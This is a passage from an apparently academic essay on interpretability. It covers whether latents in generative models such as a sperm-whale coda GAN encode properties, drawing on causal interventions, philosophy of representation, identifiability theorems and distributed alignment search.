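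| Mean frequency, whole range | 62.15 | −30.07 | −44.55 | −45.48 | −53.95 |
| Mean frequency, 1 and above | 128.58 | 10.99 | 4.56 | −8.71 | −15.18 |
| Variation of frequency within a coda, whole range | −21.17 | −21.99 | −35.85 | 7.37 | −34.01 |
| Variation of frequency within a coda, 1 and above | −10.42 | −10.42 | −30.74 | 21.09 | −21.83 |

The result for bit 0 is the clearest. Above the training range, its effect on mean frequency is more than eight times as large as that of any other bit. Bit 1 stands out mainly because it increases the number of clicks. At doses of 1 and above, bits 0, 2 and 4 reduce that number about as fast, on average, as bit 1 increases it. These averages are compatible with the curves if the other bits have most of their effect just above 1 and then level off, but the argument then depends on the shape of the curves rather than the averages. The case for bit 3 is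 the weakest. It is the only bit that makes the clicks of a coda vary more in frequency, but bit 2 reduces this variation by more than bit 3 increases it. Beguš and colleagues suspect that bits 1, 2 and 4 had not yet levelled off.

The same averages give a rough estimate of each bit's effect inside the training range, from −1 to 1. Bit 0 raises the mean frequency by about 62.15 × 13.5 ≈ 840 over the whole range of 13.5 units, but by about 128.58 × 11.5 ≈ 1,480 over the 11.5 units above 1, so it must lower the mean frequency by about 640 between −1 and 1. The same calculation for the other four bits gives falls of about 510 to 650. All five bits also increase the number of clicks between −1 and 1, by roughly 0.3 to 0.6, and bit 1's increase is in the middle of the group.

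The five bits thus behave much alike up to 1, probably because at −1 the sound is close to noise whichever bit the researchers lower. According to the preprint, bit 0 begins to separate from the others in mean frequency only at around 5. In the speech studies that Beguš and colleagues cite in their defence, effects such as reduplication already appeared inside the training range. These averages do not show such early effects for the whale network. Comparing 0 with 1, the two values that a code bit took in training, would be more informative. Without that comparison, the evidence for matching bits to properties comes from sounds generated outside the training range, which may reveal what the network learned or distort it.

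### Spacing and regularity

Bit 1 also appeared to control the timing of the clicks. Codas with more clicks tend to have shorter gaps, so the researchers grouped the generated codas by number of clicks, from 2 to 11, and estimated the effect of each bit within each group. Each bit scored +1 for every group in which raising it lengthened the average gap and −1 for every group in which raising it shortened the gap. Bit 1 scored −10, so raising it shortened the average gap in all ten groups. The other bits scored between −4 and 4. Bit 1 also scored −10 for the variation between gaps, so raising it made the codas more regular. Bit 3 scored −8 on this measure, though its effects were smaller.

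Sorting by number of clicks undoes some of the benefit of using the same noise at every dose, because the dose itself changes the number of clicks. Suppose raising bit 1 adds a click to every coda and leaves the gaps unchanged. At a low dose, noise vector A gives five clicks 0.20 seconds apart, and B gives four clicks 0.15 seconds apart. At a high dose, A gives six clicks and B gives five. The average gap in five-click codas has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15 seconds, although no coda's gaps have changed. This shift could occur in every group at once, so even a perfect score does not rule it out. The researchers could rule it out by comparing only noise vectors that give five clicks at both doses.

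Beguš and colleagues give particular weight to the longer codas. The network generated codas with up to 11 clicks, including some resembling a real nine-click type, although it had trained on none with more than five. Generated codas with more clicks had shorter gaps and more regular spacing, as biologists have observed in real codas. The researchers infer that the network learned a rule of the whales' system from the shorter codas alone. A simpler explanation for the shorter gaps is that all of a WaveGAN's outputs have the same length, so more clicks leave less room between them. The greater regularity is harder to explain this way, but it is also the measurement that would be most affected if the click detector were biased toward even spacing.

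### Dividing the credit between the bit and the noise

The third method estimates how much of the outcome is due to the bit and how much to the 95 noise latents. The researchers trained a separate model, called a surrogate, to predict the measured property from all 100 inputs. It consists of boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. The researchers deliberately left out the usual penalties that keep such a model simple, so it was free to fit accidental patterns in the noise. If its predictions still depended mainly on the bit, the bit's effect was probably not an accident.

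They divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Suppose the surrogate predicts 5 clicks given none of the inputs, 7 given only the bit, 6 given only the noise, and 9 given both. If the bit is added first, it contributes 2 and the noise contributes 2. If the noise is added first, it contributes 1 and the bit contributes 3. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.5 to the bit and 1.5 to the noise, which together account for the rise from 5 to 9. With more inputs, the calculation averages over all possible orders.

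For the number of clicks, bit 1 received most of the credit and the noise much less. At high doses, the credit for bit 1 was also similar in neighbouring runs, while the credit for bit 3 varied more. For the regularity of the clicks, the researchers let the trees become more complex and tested them on noise vectors held back from training. With bit 2, but not bit 1, the complex trees did worse on these vectors, a sign that they had picked up accidental patterns. The results for spectral regularity were less clear, because bit 4, which should have had no systematic effect, received fairly consistent credit at high doses.

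The surrogate is a more independent check than the ICE, though it uses the same generated sounds. It cannot directly compare the five bits, because only one of them varies in each set of runs. The design also favours the bit over the noise latents, since the bit varies over 13.5 units and each noise latent over only 2. Fitting the surrogate only to runs with the bit between 0 and 1 would give a fairer estimate of the bit's share in ordinary generation.

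### New samples and a new network

Beguš and colleagues drew a second set of noise vectors and repeated the analysis of click numbers on the same network. The two sets of curves matched almost exactly, which shows that 2,500 noise vectors are enough to estimate them. If the number of clicks had a standard deviation of 1.5 between noise vectors, for example, the standard error of a mean would be 1.5/√2,500, or 0.03 clicks. But more samples from one network only make the estimates for that network more precise. If bit 1 had come to control the number of clicks through an accident of training, new samples from the same network would still show that effect.

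The same bit also stood out in a version of the network saved earlier in training, after 12,500 epochs instead of 14,600. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on exactly when training stopped. But both versions come from the same training run, so the comparison doesn't show whether the result would hold with a different random starting point.

Testing whether the finding recurs requires retraining. The researchers trained another network from a different random start, this time with six code bits. Again one bit, bit 0, stood out in its effect on the number of clicks, while bit 4 kept a residual effect, as bit 3 had in the first network. The change of bit doesn't matter, because the numbering is arbitrary. Since the researchers changed both the starting point and the size of the code, the agreement is somewhat more impressive than a plain repetition would have been.

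The paper reports on only one further network, and only on the number of clicks, so it is unknown whether a bit for mean frequency or spectral regularity would appear again. In any network, some bit will have the largest effect on a given property, so a replication needs a standard, fixed in advance, for how much larger that effect must be than those of the other bits. Training ten networks and applying the same standard to each would show how often a separate bit for click number appears.

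Beguš and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that properties such as the number of clicks reliably concentrate along one or a few directions in the space of codes. They do not claim that the data and training method determine what each individual bit encodes (that the bits are "identifiable"), citing proofs that unsupervised training cannot guarantee this. A different random start can permute the latents, as it apparently did between the two networks, or rotate them, which mixes several latents together without changing the distribution of sounds. Their method still works after a permutation, but it can miss a property after a rotation. If training had split control of click number equally between two bits, raising either one alone would have had only part of the effect, and neither might have stood out, even though the network generated the same codas.

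## The view that a causal effect is not yet a representation

If ten retrained whale networks each had one bit that controlled the number of clicks, the result could not be put down to an accident of training, but the bit might still only change the number of clicks without representing it. A faulty fuel pump can stop a car, but nothing in the pump represents the car's speed. The speedometer needle does represent it, although bending the needle doesn't change how fast the car goes.

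Holders of the second view argue that an intervention shows that a part has an effect, but nearly every part of a working machine affects something, and few parts represent anything. They conclude that a researcher needs more than a latent's effect on doors or clicks to claim that it represents them.

### The howling radio

The psychologist Richard Gregory, author of *The brain as an engineering problem* (1961), explains this point with a radio in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a 2006 interview. If someone removes a part, the radio may howl, but this does not make the part a howl suppressor. The radio is now a different machine, in which every other part works under new conditions. Gregory thought that many neurologists made this mistake when they concluded that a damaged region had been preventing the patient's symptom.

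A feedback loop could produce the howl. Suppose a little of the radio's output leaks back to its input, and each trip round this loop multiplies the leak by 0.8, so that about a tenth of it is left after ten trips. One part in the loop keeps the volume down by halving whatever passes through it. If someone removes this part and joins the wires, each trip multiplies the leak by 1.6, and after ten trips it is about 110 times as strong. The effect is large and would recur every time, but it comes from the whole loop. Removing any other part that halved the signal would do the same, so someone who ran a series of such experiments could wrongly conclude that the radio contains several howl suppressors.

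Gregory's objection is strongest when an ablation makes something new appear. An ablation that makes something disappear is better compared to removing a radio's battery, which silences the radio even though the battery carries none of the programme. But removing the battery silences every station, whereas ablating the tree units in GAN Dissection removed trees and left the buildings in place. Such a specific effect seems less vulnerable to the objection.

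### One transistor at a time

Specific effects can mislead too, as Jonas and Kording (2017) showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the results could be checked against how it actually works. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

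Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385, about 11%, stopped one or two of the games. Jonas and Kording reject the idea that one of these might be a "Donkey Kong transistor" as "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any one game.

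Damage to such a general part could cause a specific failure. Adding 4 + 3 in binary (100 + 011) requires no carrying, but adding 6 + 3 (110 + 011) does. If a broken transistor stops the chip from carrying, it still gets 7 for 4 + 3 but gets 5 for 6 + 3. A game that needs to compute 6 + 3 to start may then crash, while a game that needs only sums without carrying runs normally.

Correlations were no more reliable. A few transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording show five of them, though they know from the chip's design that none is directly related to that brightness.

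The comparison with generative models is imperfect. The instructions for Donkey Kong come from outside the processor, so no transistor could have represented the game, whereas what a generator has learned about trees must be in the generator. Jonas and Kording also tested only the removal of transistors, whereas Bau and colleagues inserted doors as well as removing objects. It is hard to imagine a transistor that would make Donkey Kong appear on a machine running Pitfall. Jonas and Kording themselves warn against generalising from processors to brains, and think their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

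Their result exposes a weakness in the control for specificity, though it does not refute the work on doors and trees. Three games are too few to distinguish a part with one special job from a part with a general job that only some games need. Testing a latent on only two or three properties of the output has the same problem.

Researchers can use lesions to identify the right part of a system. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about brain research, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out those that no longer display video properly, finds that the damage overlaps at the video card, and concludes that the card is necessary for video. She is right, but only because the computer has a component devoted to video. She could not have learned this from the damage alone, and she still doesn't know how the card works.

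### Information, use and error

What further evidence would be enough? Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for language models. She divides a network at one layer. The first part takes an input s, such as a sentence, and computes a list of activations, h(s). The second part computes the output from h(s). The activations represent a property of the inputs if

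1. they carry information about the property;
2. the network uses that information to perform its task;
3. they could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

One of Harding's examples is a language model that judges grammar and wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Perhaps the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something inside the model represents parts of speech and, in this case, represents the wrong one. Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

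Neuroscientists have drawn up similar lists. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, require a representation to correlate with what it represents, help cause behaviour, be indispensable to that behaviour, and have a purpose that determines what counts as an error. The published version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), reduces the list to three. They illustrate purpose with an animal that flees from a looming dark shape. Its brain activity tracks a harmless pattern of light, but fleeing is useful because it helps the animal avoid danger. If the activity represents danger, a false alarm is an error even when the animal has registered the light correctly.

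Requiring a unit to be indispensable before it counts as a representation seems too strict for neural networks. Bau and colleagues' kitchen generator could draw large windows while its window unit was inactive, and it would be odd to say that a unit stops representing windows because it has a substitute.

In *What are representations for?* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao distinguishes activity that merely varies with something from activity that has a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. In a neural network, the user would normally be the later layers, but a part of the network can affect those layers without supplying them with information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that Cao co-wrote, gives the example of a frog. A stroke might disrupt the frog's attacks on prey, and stimulating exactly the right neurons might make it snap at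 a worm that is not there. Both change the behaviour, but only the stimulation does so through what the neurons stand for.

Even then, the content of the representation may remain uncertain. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls its strikes, but they still disagree about whether the activity means "frog food" or "small moving object". Similarly, the door units might encode an opening in a wall rather than a door.

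The most disputed criterion is that a representation must be capable of error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why philosophers wanted such a criterion. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is a fire, so a state that only carried information could never be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) nevertheless leaves error off its list of criteria, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its purposes. A researcher may well be able to identify a representation without testing for error separately, but it is much harder to accept something as a representation if nothing would count as an error.

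### Which experiment tests which criterion

An "independent standard" is a way of knowing what a hidden unit should indicate without looking at the model's output.

| Experiment | Information | Use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without intervention | Yes | No | Yes, with an independent standard |
| Ablation | No | Yes, if the rest of the network still works normally | No |
| Double dissociation | No | Yes, for two functions | No |
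| Stimulation within the normal range | No | Yes, for the values tested | Yes, with an independent standard |
| Extreme values | No | Only if the effect also occurs at normal values | No |

Input latents differ in one respect. Within the training range, setting one is equivalent on average to sampling, so the intervention also measures information.

The entries for use assume that the intervention affects only the property in question. Harding's version of ablation is meant to remove the information about one property and leave the activations otherwise unchanged, whereas forcing a unit to zero removes everything the unit carried. To test for error, she proposes changing which value of the property the later part of the network acts on. In the example of the waltzes, a researcher could replace the pattern for a verb with the pattern for a noun. If the model then accepted the sentence, that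 would be good evidence that it had misrepresented the word.

Experiments on monkeys come close to meeting all three criteria. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of area MT, a brain region whose neurons respond to the direction of motion. Damage to the area impairs the perception of motion. Stimulating neurons that prefer one direction makes a monkey more likely to report motion in that direction. Because the experimenters control what is on the screen, they know when the report is wrong.

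### Input latents receive nothing from the world

An input latent is a random number that nothing on a screen affects, so it cannot carry information about a stimulus the way neurons in visual area MT do.

The usual measure of information does not register this difference. Pohl and colleagues define the mutual information between two variables as

I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x|y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

where H(x) is the uncertainty about x and H(x|y) is the average uncertainty that remains once y is known. The two expressions are equal, so the result is the same whether trees cause a latent's value or the latent causes trees. Baker, Lange and colleagues point out that if carrying information were enough, causes would represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. Green leaves would represent past sunlight, and the sunlight would represent the leaves.

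Hidden units receive values computed from z, and Harding's division into two parts still applies with z in place of the sentence. But the property has no true value for each z, as it does for each sentence. In "John danced waltzes across the room", "waltzes" is a noun regardless of how the model processes it. z is a list of random numbers, and there is no tree until the generator produces one. A tree unit could be right or wrong only about the finished picture, which the unit itself helps to produce.

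Treating a latent as an instruction rather than a report is one way to allow for error. An instruction can't be false, but it can be carried out wrongly, as when a kitchen sends out the wrong dish. In the network that Beguš trained on repeated syllables, the code [0, 1] might mean "repeat the first syllable" and [1, 0] "do not repeat it". On that reading, the first code failed in 40 of 100 sounds and the second in 22. But the data fit equally well if the first code means "repeat the syllable 60% of the time", and then those 40 sounds are not errors. Likewise, if the door units mean "a door here, if the surroundings permit one", the absence of a door in an empty sky is not an error.

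Perception raises this problem too. People often see faces in electrical outlets, and Baker, Lange and colleagues consider a brain area that responds to both. If we go only by the information the area carries, it correctly represents "a face or an outlet". We can call its response to outlets an error only if we assume that the area is for recognising faces.

Training might supply the corresponding assumption for a generator. Harding notes that an artificial network's task is easier to specify than an animal's, because training optimises an explicit objective. In InfoGAN, an image fails by the standard of training if the network Q recovers the wrong code from it. But a code that mixed slant with width could meet that standard equally well, and training sets no such standard for an individual noise latent.

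An appeal to training also limits what can count as a latent's purpose. No whale sound made with a code bit at 12.5 was scored during training, so training cannot have selected the bit for an effect that occurs only at that value. This doesn't rule out an effect that is already present at ordinary values and grows clearer at 12.5.

The most promising solution is to find a latent that also describes real examples. A VAE's encoder sets the latents from a photograph. If it gives a frowning face the value that makes the decoder draw a smile, the latent misrepresents the photograph. In a model that follows prompts, a feature for green could likewise be wrong if it is active when the prompt is for a red dress. Place cells, which Baker, Lange and colleagues discuss, are a biological parallel. Neuroscientists sometimes interpret these neurons as representing routes a mouse has only imagined. Such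 a route cannot have caused the activity, but the same cells respond to real places at other times, which is a reason to interpret them this way.

A GAN has no encoder, but in the whale network Q could partly take its place. Researchers could run Q on recordings of real codas and see whether its estimate for bit 1 rises with the number of clicks. If it did, the bit would be connected to real clicks as well as generated ones. But the generator does not use Q's estimate when it produces a new coda.

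### When "encodes" means only control

A researcher who works on generators may reply that none of this matters, because saying that a latent encodes a property only ever meant that the latent controls the property reliably and specifically, and an intervention can establish that directly.

The reply has considerable merit. Baker, Lange and colleagues do not rank the concepts of representation they review, and they regard the concept based on information alone as common and useful in machine learning. Pohl and colleagues explicitly leave imaginings and goals out of their framework because these can occur whatever the state of the world. An input latent is arguably more like a goal than a perception, so it may be unfair to judge it by standards designed for perception.

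The reply also makes the claim measurable. Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of a response r to a feature s as

I(s; r) / H(s)

which is the share of the uncertainty about s that knowing r removes. It is 0 if r says nothing about s and 1 if it settles the matter. For the network with repeated syllables, let r be the code and s whether the word is reduplicated. With the two codes equally likely, the counts of 22 and 60 in 100 give a sensitivity of about 0.11. With a 5 in place of the 1, the counts of 2 and 87 give about 0.65. In this network, then, the code controls reduplication fairly reliably at the extreme setting but only weakly at the values used in training. Anyone who defines encoding as reliable control has to say at which values the control is reliable.

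This definition makes the claim weaker than it may seem. A radio's volume knob controls loudness reliably and specifically, but nobody concludes that the radio has learned anything about loudness. Likewise, bit 1 can encode the number of clicks, on this definition, whether or not the network has learned a rule of the whales' system. Evidence for a rule has to come from elsewhere, as it did when Beguš's network produced reduplicated words with an s, though its training data had no such words. Those outputs are evidence about the network as a whole, and would remain so even if no single latent controlled reduplication.

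The definition also gives no reason to prefer one description of a latent's effects over another. Raising bit 1 adds clicks and appears to shorten the gaps between them. If encoding is only control, the bit encodes both. The claim that it primarily encodes the number of clicks can then mean only that this effect is larger, but clicks and seconds have no common scale on which to compare them.

Control alone also cannot explain a model's mistakes the way that misreading "waltzes" as a verb would explain a mistake by a language model. If a setting that usually produces a tree fails to produce one, this shows that the researcher's control is imperfect, but not that the model made a mistake.

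A latent can still stand for something to a person outside the model. Baker, Lange and colleagues observe that scientists treat the blood oxygen level in a brain region as a sign of neural activity, without supposing that the brain uses it that way. In the same sense, someone who edits pictures by turning up door units can treat those units as standing for doors, whatever the units do in the generator.

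## The view that a single latent is the wrong unit

People who hold the third view doubt that we should ask whether bit 1 represents or merely controls the number of clicks, because the question assumes that a single bit is the right unit. They think a model may store a property along a direction, which is a fixed recipe for changing many latents together, such as "raise one by 0.6 and lower another by 0.8". Some properties may need a subspace of two or more directions. For example, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models store the days of the week in a circle, which takes two directions to describe.

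If this view is right, testing latents one at a time can miss a property, as it could in the whale network if two bits shared control of the clicks. It can also misdescribe a latent that contributes to several properties, because a researcher who measures only one of those properties will name the latent after it.

In the speech experiments, for example, the coefficients in Beguš's regression describe the direction in the space of 100 latents along which the log-odds of an s rise fastest. Beguš moved the latents roughly along this direction when he set seven of them to the ends of their training range. If seven latents have equal coefficients, one of them alone has to move seven times as far to have the same effect. This may partly explain why z₁₁ needed a value as extreme as −15 to match their combined effect.

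### Two models with the same output

Suppose a model draws coloured discs from two independent latents, each with a standard normal distribution. The latent z₁ sets the size of the disc and z₂ sets its colour on a scale from blue to red. Now build another model with latents w₁ and w₂, also independent and standard normal, which begins by computing

z₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2

z₂ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2

and then draws the disc as before. This rotates the latent space by 45 degrees. Both z₁ and z₂ still have a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for normal variables built in this way, zero covariance means independence. So z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution as in the original model, and the two models produce the same discs with the same frequencies.

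But interventions on single latents give different results in the two models. In the original model, raising z₁ by 1 raises size by 1 and does not change colour. In the rotated model, raising w₁ by 1 raises both size and colour by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Raising w₂ by 1 lowers size by 0.71 and raises colour by 0.71. To change only size, a researcher has to raise w₁ and lower w₂ by the same amount. A researcher who measured only size would report a latent for size in both models.

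The rotated model need not be more complicated, because many generators begin by multiplying their inputs by a table of learned weights, and a different table can do the rotation and the multiplication in one step.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that there are at least two latents and that these are continuous and independent, so that their joint density is a product:

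p(z) = p₁(z₁) · p₂(z₂) · … · p_d(z_d), with d > 1

Suppose a model has two or more independent continuous latents, z. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the latent space to itself such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every new latent depends on every old one almost everywhere. One can construct f by converting each latent to a standard normal variable, applying a rotation or reflection that mixes all of them, and converting the results back. This result therefore also covers uniform latents, such as the noise in Beguš's networks. A training method that sees only the outputs cannot distinguish a model with latents z from one with latents f(z), so no such method can guarantee disentangled latents for arbitrary data.

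A clean positive result still holds despite the theorem. If a researcher moves one latent across its range and only the size changes, that latent controls size in that network, even though other networks could have produced the same discs. The theorem is a bigger problem for negative results, because finding no latent for size is not evidence that the model lacks a direction for it.

The averages from the whale network give a rough estimate of how closely its individual bits correspond to properties. If the effects of the five bits add, their average slopes for a property form a direction, and each bit's share of that direction is its squared slope divided by the sum of the squared slopes. At doses of 1 and above, bit 0's share of the direction for mean frequency is 97%, while bit 1's share of the direction for number of clicks is only 22%. The direction that adds clicks fastest would raise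 bit 1 and lower bits 0, 2 and 4 by similar amounts, and would add clicks about twice as fast as raising bit 1 alone. This calculation ignores that some of the curves level off, and the effects may not add, since the researchers varied only one bit at a time. But on these figures, a single bit describes frequency much better than it describes the number of clicks.

### Relabelling five code bits

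The theorem applies to latents with a continuous density, so it doesn't cover code bits that took only the values 0 and 1 in training. A simpler argument does. Five fair bits form 32 equally likely code words. Let c be the code word and x the sound. The information the sound carries about the code is

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c|x)

where H(c) is 5 bits. Now rename the 32 code words in any way that keeps them distinct, and call the new name c′. Anyone who knows c can work out c′, and the reverse, so H(c′) = H(c) and H(c′|x) = H(c|x). Hence I(c′; x) = I(c; x). The new words are also equally likely, so the sounds keep their frequencies.

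There are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to rename 32 words. If each bit originally controlled one two-valued property, only 3,840 of these would preserve that arrangement, by reordering the bits, swapping 0 and 1 within some of them, or both. The information term has the same value for every renaming.

Renaming can even hide a property from tests on single bits. Suppose bit A originally sets the number of clicks and bit B sets the pitch. Exchanging the code words 10 and 11 gives

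| Bit A | Bit B | Clicks | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Few | Low |
| 0 | 1 | Few | High |
| 1 | 0 | Many | High |
| 1 | 1 | Many | Low |

The code still determines the pitch completely. But raising bit B raises the pitch when A is 0 and lowers it when A is 1, so its average effect is zero, as is bit A's. If a researcher instead keeps the other bit at zero, as Beguš and colleagues did, each bit appears to raise the pitch.

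Running all 32 code words with the same 2,500 noise vectors would reveal such combinations. This would require generating 80,000 sounds, fewer than a third of the number the whale researchers generated, and would use only codes that appeared in the network's training.

### Why training may still favour single latents

Locatello and colleagues leave open whether disentangled latents are possible in practice. Their theorem is about arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that suits some solutions better than others. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. Several features of networks could cause this.

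Smoothness could explain why a model would avoid most ways of renaming the 32 code words. These renamings would give unrelated sounds to codes that differ in only one bit, which a network that responds smoothly to its inputs should find harder to learn. But smoothness cannot explain why a model would avoid the 45-degree rotation, because that rotation leaves all distances between latent points unchanged.

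Training may favour tidy codes if the network Q estimates each bit separately. Suppose Q cannot distinguish sounds with few clicks from sounds with many. These two possibilities differ in one bit in the original code but in both bits in the table above, so the code in the table leaves Q with two uncertain bits instead of one and a worse score. The original code then has an advantage in training, which disappears if Q can recover every code perfectly.

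A VAE can favour particular directions too. Its encoder usually treats the errors in different latents as independent. If a picture determines size precisely but colour only loosely, this assumption works well when one latent stands for size and another for colour. After the rotation, the errors in the two latents would be correlated, which such an encoder cannot represent. If the picture determines both equally well, the encoder works equally well after the rotation.

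There is a more general reason to treat individual hidden units as special. Many networks apply a simple function to each unit separately, such as replacing negative values with zero, and rotating the units first changes the result. Sutter and colleagues use the name "privileged bases hypothesis" for the idea that individual units are special in this way, and they describe most of the evidence for it as indirect.

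Locatello and colleagues ran the largest test of what training does, using more than 12,000 VAEs. They trained the models with six objectives meant to encourage disentanglement, at six strengths each, on seven collections of simple pictures and from 50 random starts. They scored the models on six measures. One, the mutual information gap, measures how much more the most informative latent reveals about a property than the next most informative one does. For the rotated discs the gap would be zero, because w₁ and w₂ are equally informative about size.

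The choice of objective explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. The objective and its strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. Models with poor settings often outscored models with good settings because they had a better start. Choosing settings by their score on one dataset and applying them to another matched or beat a random choice in only 59.3% of trials. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

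So training sometimes favours one property per latent, but not reliably. The experiment cannot show whether a different architecture would help, since all the models used the same one. It also covered only VAEs, and InfoGAN's digits and the Progressive GAN's tree units suggest that GANs can do fairly well. But the whale result calls for caution, because it rests on two training runs and the random start has a large effect.

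### How specific single latents are in autoencoders

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, tested latents by intervention. They trained six types of VAE on five collections of pictures, with three random starts for each combination, making 90 models. For each latent i they measured the strength of its effect,

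CES(i) = E‖D(z) − D(z̃ᵢ)‖²

where D is the decoder and z̃ᵢ is the latent vector z with latent i set to a fixed value. They also defined its specificity,

S(i) = 1 / (H(pᵢ) + ε)

where pᵢ gives each pixel's share of the total squared change, H is the entropy of those shares and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A latent that changes ten pixels equally has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3, and a specificity of about 0.43. One that changes 1,000 pixels equally scores about 0.14.

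Specificity in this sense measures where the picture changes, so it is a poor test of whether a latent controls one property. A latent that changed only the background colour would score low because the background is large, while one that changed both the shape and the colour of a mouth would score high. In the disc example, size and colour affect mostly the same pixels, so the rotation would hardly change the score.

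DCI disentanglement is an established measure that is high when each latent helps to predict only one property. Within each of five collections of pictures, models that scored higher on this measure tended to have latents with weaker effects. Roy and colleagues suggest that a stronger training penalty makes some latents inactive and leaves each of the others with a single property, which reduces the average effect. This would fit the digit-drawing VAE of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in which eight of the ten latents had no visible effect. The comparison is between whole models rather than between latents in one model, but it suggests that a large visible effect is not a sign that a latent represents only one property.

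Roy and colleagues also found almost no effects in a VAE that uses entries from a learned list instead of continuous latents. They attribute this to the method, since gradually changing a number makes little sense when the model is built to use entries from a list.

### Groups of units

If single units are too small, researchers can look for groups. Besserve and colleagues call a group of units modular if any values the group can take can occur with any values the other units can take. In the toy networks where h₁ and h₂ both copied z, h₁ alone is not modular. If a third unit depended on a separate input, h₁ and h₂ would be modular as a group, and researchers could change them together without going off-distribution.

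To find out what a group does, Besserve and colleagues make hybrid pictures:

1. They draw two random inputs and generate a picture from each.
2. At one layer, they take the group's values from one run and the values of all the other units from the other run.
3. They run the rest of the network on this combination to produce the hybrid.
4. They measure how far each pixel of the hybrid differs from the picture that supplied the other units' values.
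5. They average the absolute differences over many pairs of inputs to get an influence map, which shows where in the picture the group has an effect.

They find groups by clustering units with similar influence maps, which requires no labels or segmentation model. In a GAN trained on celebrity faces, they use each cluster as a module for making hybrids. The group's values always come from a real run, so they are realistic as a set. This was not guaranteed when Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units to fixed values.

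But grouping units by where they act has much the same weakness as the specificity score, since it may not separate two properties that affect the same part of the picture. Grouping whole units also cannot undo a rotation. In the rotated disc model, w₁ and w₂ together control both size and colour, so putting them in one group shows that the group encodes both properties but not how to separate them.

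### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for directions instead of units. Researchers start with a guess about the algorithm the network uses, then look for a subspace that acts as one of the algorithm's variables.

A common test case is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The proposed algorithm works out whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two answers. To look for a variable that records whether the left pair matches, researchers proceed as follows:

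1. They choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions the variable should occupy.
2. They apply a rotation to the layer's hidden values, so that each new coordinate mixes many units.
3. They run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. Say that both pairs in the base match, while the left pair in the source does not.
4. They replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, undo the rotation, and let the network finish.
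5. They make the same replacement in the algorithm. It now has a left pair that doesn't match and a right pair that does, so its answer changes from "alike" to "not alike".
6. They adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's over many such pairs of inputs.
7. They measure agreement on new pairs. This score is the interchange intervention accuracy, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all the interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

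The same procedure would work on the rotated disc model. Let the base be w = (1, 1), with size 0 and colour 1.41, and the source be w = (1, −1), with size 1.41 and colour 0. Replacing w₁ alone changes nothing, since both inputs have the same w₁. Replacing w₂ alone turns the base into the source, so size and colour both change. But replacing the coordinate (w₁ − w₂)/√2 gives w = (2, 0), a disc with the source's size and the base's colour.

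At least one trained network shows the advantage over single units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that researchers could not match the algorithm for the two pairs to sets of individual units, but could once they rotated the layer. The original experiments achieved perfect alignments both for equality and for lexical entailment, which is whether one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog". But closer inspection showed that the entailment subspace could be broken down into parts that represented the words' identities. The network might therefore have stored which words it was given rather than the relation between them, and the perfect alignment did not distinguish these two possibilities.

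Researchers also have to choose the size of the subspace by hand, although an extension in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it during the search. Once they find a subspace, they can ablate it or swap values in it.

### When the search can fit anything

A rotation is a fairly rigid way to rearrange a layer. If a model stores information along curves, researchers may need a more flexible alignment map, which is the function that converts hidden values into the new coordinates. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map except that it be invertible, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

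- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital pictures are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to follow the algorithm's order of steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
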